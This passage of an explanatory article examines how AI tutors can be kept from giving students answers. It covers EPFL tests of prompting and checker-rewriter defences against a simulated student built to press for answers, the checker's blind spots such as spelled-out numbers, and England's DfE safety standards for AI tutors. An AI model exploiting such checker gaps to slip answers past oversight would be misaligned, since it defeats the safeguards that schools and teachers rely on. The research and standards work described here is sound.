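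No real students took part, and Pisan doesn't claim that the tutor improves learning. A planned study would use a test two weeks later to compare students with no tutor, students with this tutor, and students whose tutor has explain mode switched on. This comparison would separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of having a tutor, which the Turkish trial could not do cleanly.

### Reasoning first or checking afterwards

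Pisan's system needs learner records, a detector for one programming language and several models. Zhao and colleagues at EPFL tested two simpler defences on tutors that had often given the answer to persistent students.

A prompt can tell the tutor to write out its reasoning in a separate field before replying, including how to guide the student without revealing the answer. This is still prompting, because nothing outside the model checks the result.

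The second defence is an external check. The tutor writes a draft, and a judge model looks for the answer in it. If the judge finds the answer, another model rewrites the draft before the student sees it.

The table shows how often each tutor gave away the answer to the student model trained to press for it.

| Tutor | No defence | Reasoning first | Checker and rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
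| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |

The prompt did at least as well as the external check for all three tutors, so putting a check outside the model is not automatically better than improving the prompt. How well both defences worked also depended heavily on the model. They made Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B far more reliable, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave many students the answer. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B.

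On multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and philosophy, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 88% of conversations without a defence, 10% with reasoning and 61% with the checker. On programming tasks, reasoning reduced its leakage from 88% to 41%. A school using a small model would therefore have to test a defence on each kind of exercise it sets.

The rewriter was probably the weak point of the external check. Zhao and colleagues seem to have used the same judge to check the drafts and to score the results. If so, most of the leaks they counted came from rewritten replies that still contained the answer, and their figures leave out any leak the judge missed both times. The judge's verdicts matched people's well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement), but this was measured on only 30 examples. The judge checked only messages that contained the answer in digits, so it could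 have missed a reply that gave the answer as "eighteen".

A simple calculation shows how much the rewriter matters. Let $d$ be the chance that a draft contains the answer, $m$ the chance that the checker misses it, and $r$ the chance that a rewrite still contains it. The chance that a reply leaks is

$$d\,[\,m + (1-m)\,r\,].$$

Suppose $d = 20\%$, $m = 5\%$ and $r = 50\%$. About 10.5% of replies then leak. If replies are independent, 67% of ten-reply conversations contain a leak, compared with 89% without any check. If the server instead sends a fixed message whenever the checker finds a leak, as Pisan's system does after a reply fails the detector's check a second time, $r$ is zero and leaks fall to 1% of replies, or about 10% of conversations. The fixed message is less useful to the student, so a developer might allow one rewrite, check it again and send the fixed message only if the rewrite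 also fails.

Neither defence seems to have made the tutors much less helpful. The ordinary simulated student solved 61% of problems with the undefended Qwen2.5-7B tutor, 61% when the tutor reasoned first and 66% with the checker. The figures for the other two tutors changed by no more than four points. This is only indirect evidence, since the simulated student could solve some problems without help and the researchers did not measure the quality of the hints.

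### England's product safety standards

People choosing a tutor for a school can rarely inspect its policy core or run a test like EPFL's. In England, they can consult the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, last updated on 19 January 2026. These are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges, and they cover much more than whether a tutor gives away answers.

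The first version, *Generative AI* (2025), described itself as focused on outcomes and left companies to choose their own approach. The 2026 version drops that statement. It keeps many of the earlier outcomes but adds sections on cognitive development, emotional development, mental health and manipulation, several of which prescribe particular methods. The table gives examples, with the kind of mechanism that could enforce each one.

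| What the department expects | Outcome or method | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable prevention of access to harmful content | Outcome | Filters, which will make some errors |
| Hints or partial steps first, then more detail | Method | A prompt, or a ceiling like Pisan's |
| A full solution only after a genuine attempt | Method | Code can require an attempt, but a model or person must judge whether it is genuine |
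| Friction or a teacher's approval before switching to a mode that gives solutions more readily | Method | Code |
| A hard limit on session time that the learner cannot bypass | Method | Code |

The department expects filters to keep working throughout a conversation, to handle different languages, images, misspellings and abbreviations, and to take account of context and the learner's age and needs. In 2025 a company could rely on a separate filter that worked on top of its product. The 2026 version says filtering should be part of the product a school buys. A company can still build that filter as separate software, because the section on design accepts "a separate safety layer".

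The department sets no maximum error rate for any of this, and no limit on how many harmless questions a filter may block. The Educational Guardrail System appeared to stop about 86% of harmful requests in one test, but the department's wording doesn't make clear whether that meets the standard of "effectively and reliably".

The testing requirements are similarly open to interpretation. Companies should do "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users, but two dozen scripted messages and 6,000 varied ones could both count as sufficient, although they support very different conclusions. Companies should also test new versions or models before release, which addresses the problem CS50 had when it changed models. The department also expects robust protection against users who try to jailbreak a product to reach "prohibited material", but it does not say whether that includes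 the solution to a homework problem.

The section on cognitive development is much more specific. By default, products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should ask for a first step or an explanation before helping. A tutor with only a "no answers" line in its prompt would meet part of these requirements. ChatGPT's study mode, as OpenAI launched it, would probably fall short because students could switch it off mid-conversation.

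There is a good case for naming teaching methods, because an inspector can open a product and see whether it asks for an attempt before showing a solution, whereas measuring its effect on learning takes a controlled trial. But a method may be wrong for some students or lessons. The evidence that hints-only tutors beat ordinary practice is mixed, and a lesson that opens with a complete worked example, as many textbook chapters do, would need an exception. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, and says it may revise the list as research develops. It also expects companies to publish a plan for monitoring the effect on children's development, including outcome measures.

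Rules about methods can also exclude designs that developers chose for good reasons. In English schools, products should generally avoid names, characters and phrases such as "I think", which could make software seem like a person. Pisan's tutor imitates the course instructor so that withholding an answer feels like coaching, and CS50's tutor presents itself as a duck. Neither is a product for English schools, but a company that copied either design for that market would have to change it.

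The monitoring requirements could supply evidence that the tutoring studies lack. Products should log messages and replies, alert staff to harmful content or signs that a student may be at risk, and report how often learners ask the system to do their thinking for them and how often it does. Ordinary code can count clicks on a button that reveals a solution, or text pasted into an answer box. Recognising the same request in a chat message usually takes a model, which will make mistakes. Even so, a few months of these records from real classes would give a much better idea of how many students press for answers than any test with invented students.

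In November 2026 the department proposed a certification scheme for educational technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme and that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies join. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) says the proposals cover AI tutors.

A certifier would have to turn words such as "reliably" into a test, with a specific set of messages and a limit on failures. A strict test could reject good products. If the certifier sent 300 messages and allowed no failures, it would reject nearly every tutor that fails on 1% of such messages, but also about 26% of tutors that fail on only 0.1%.
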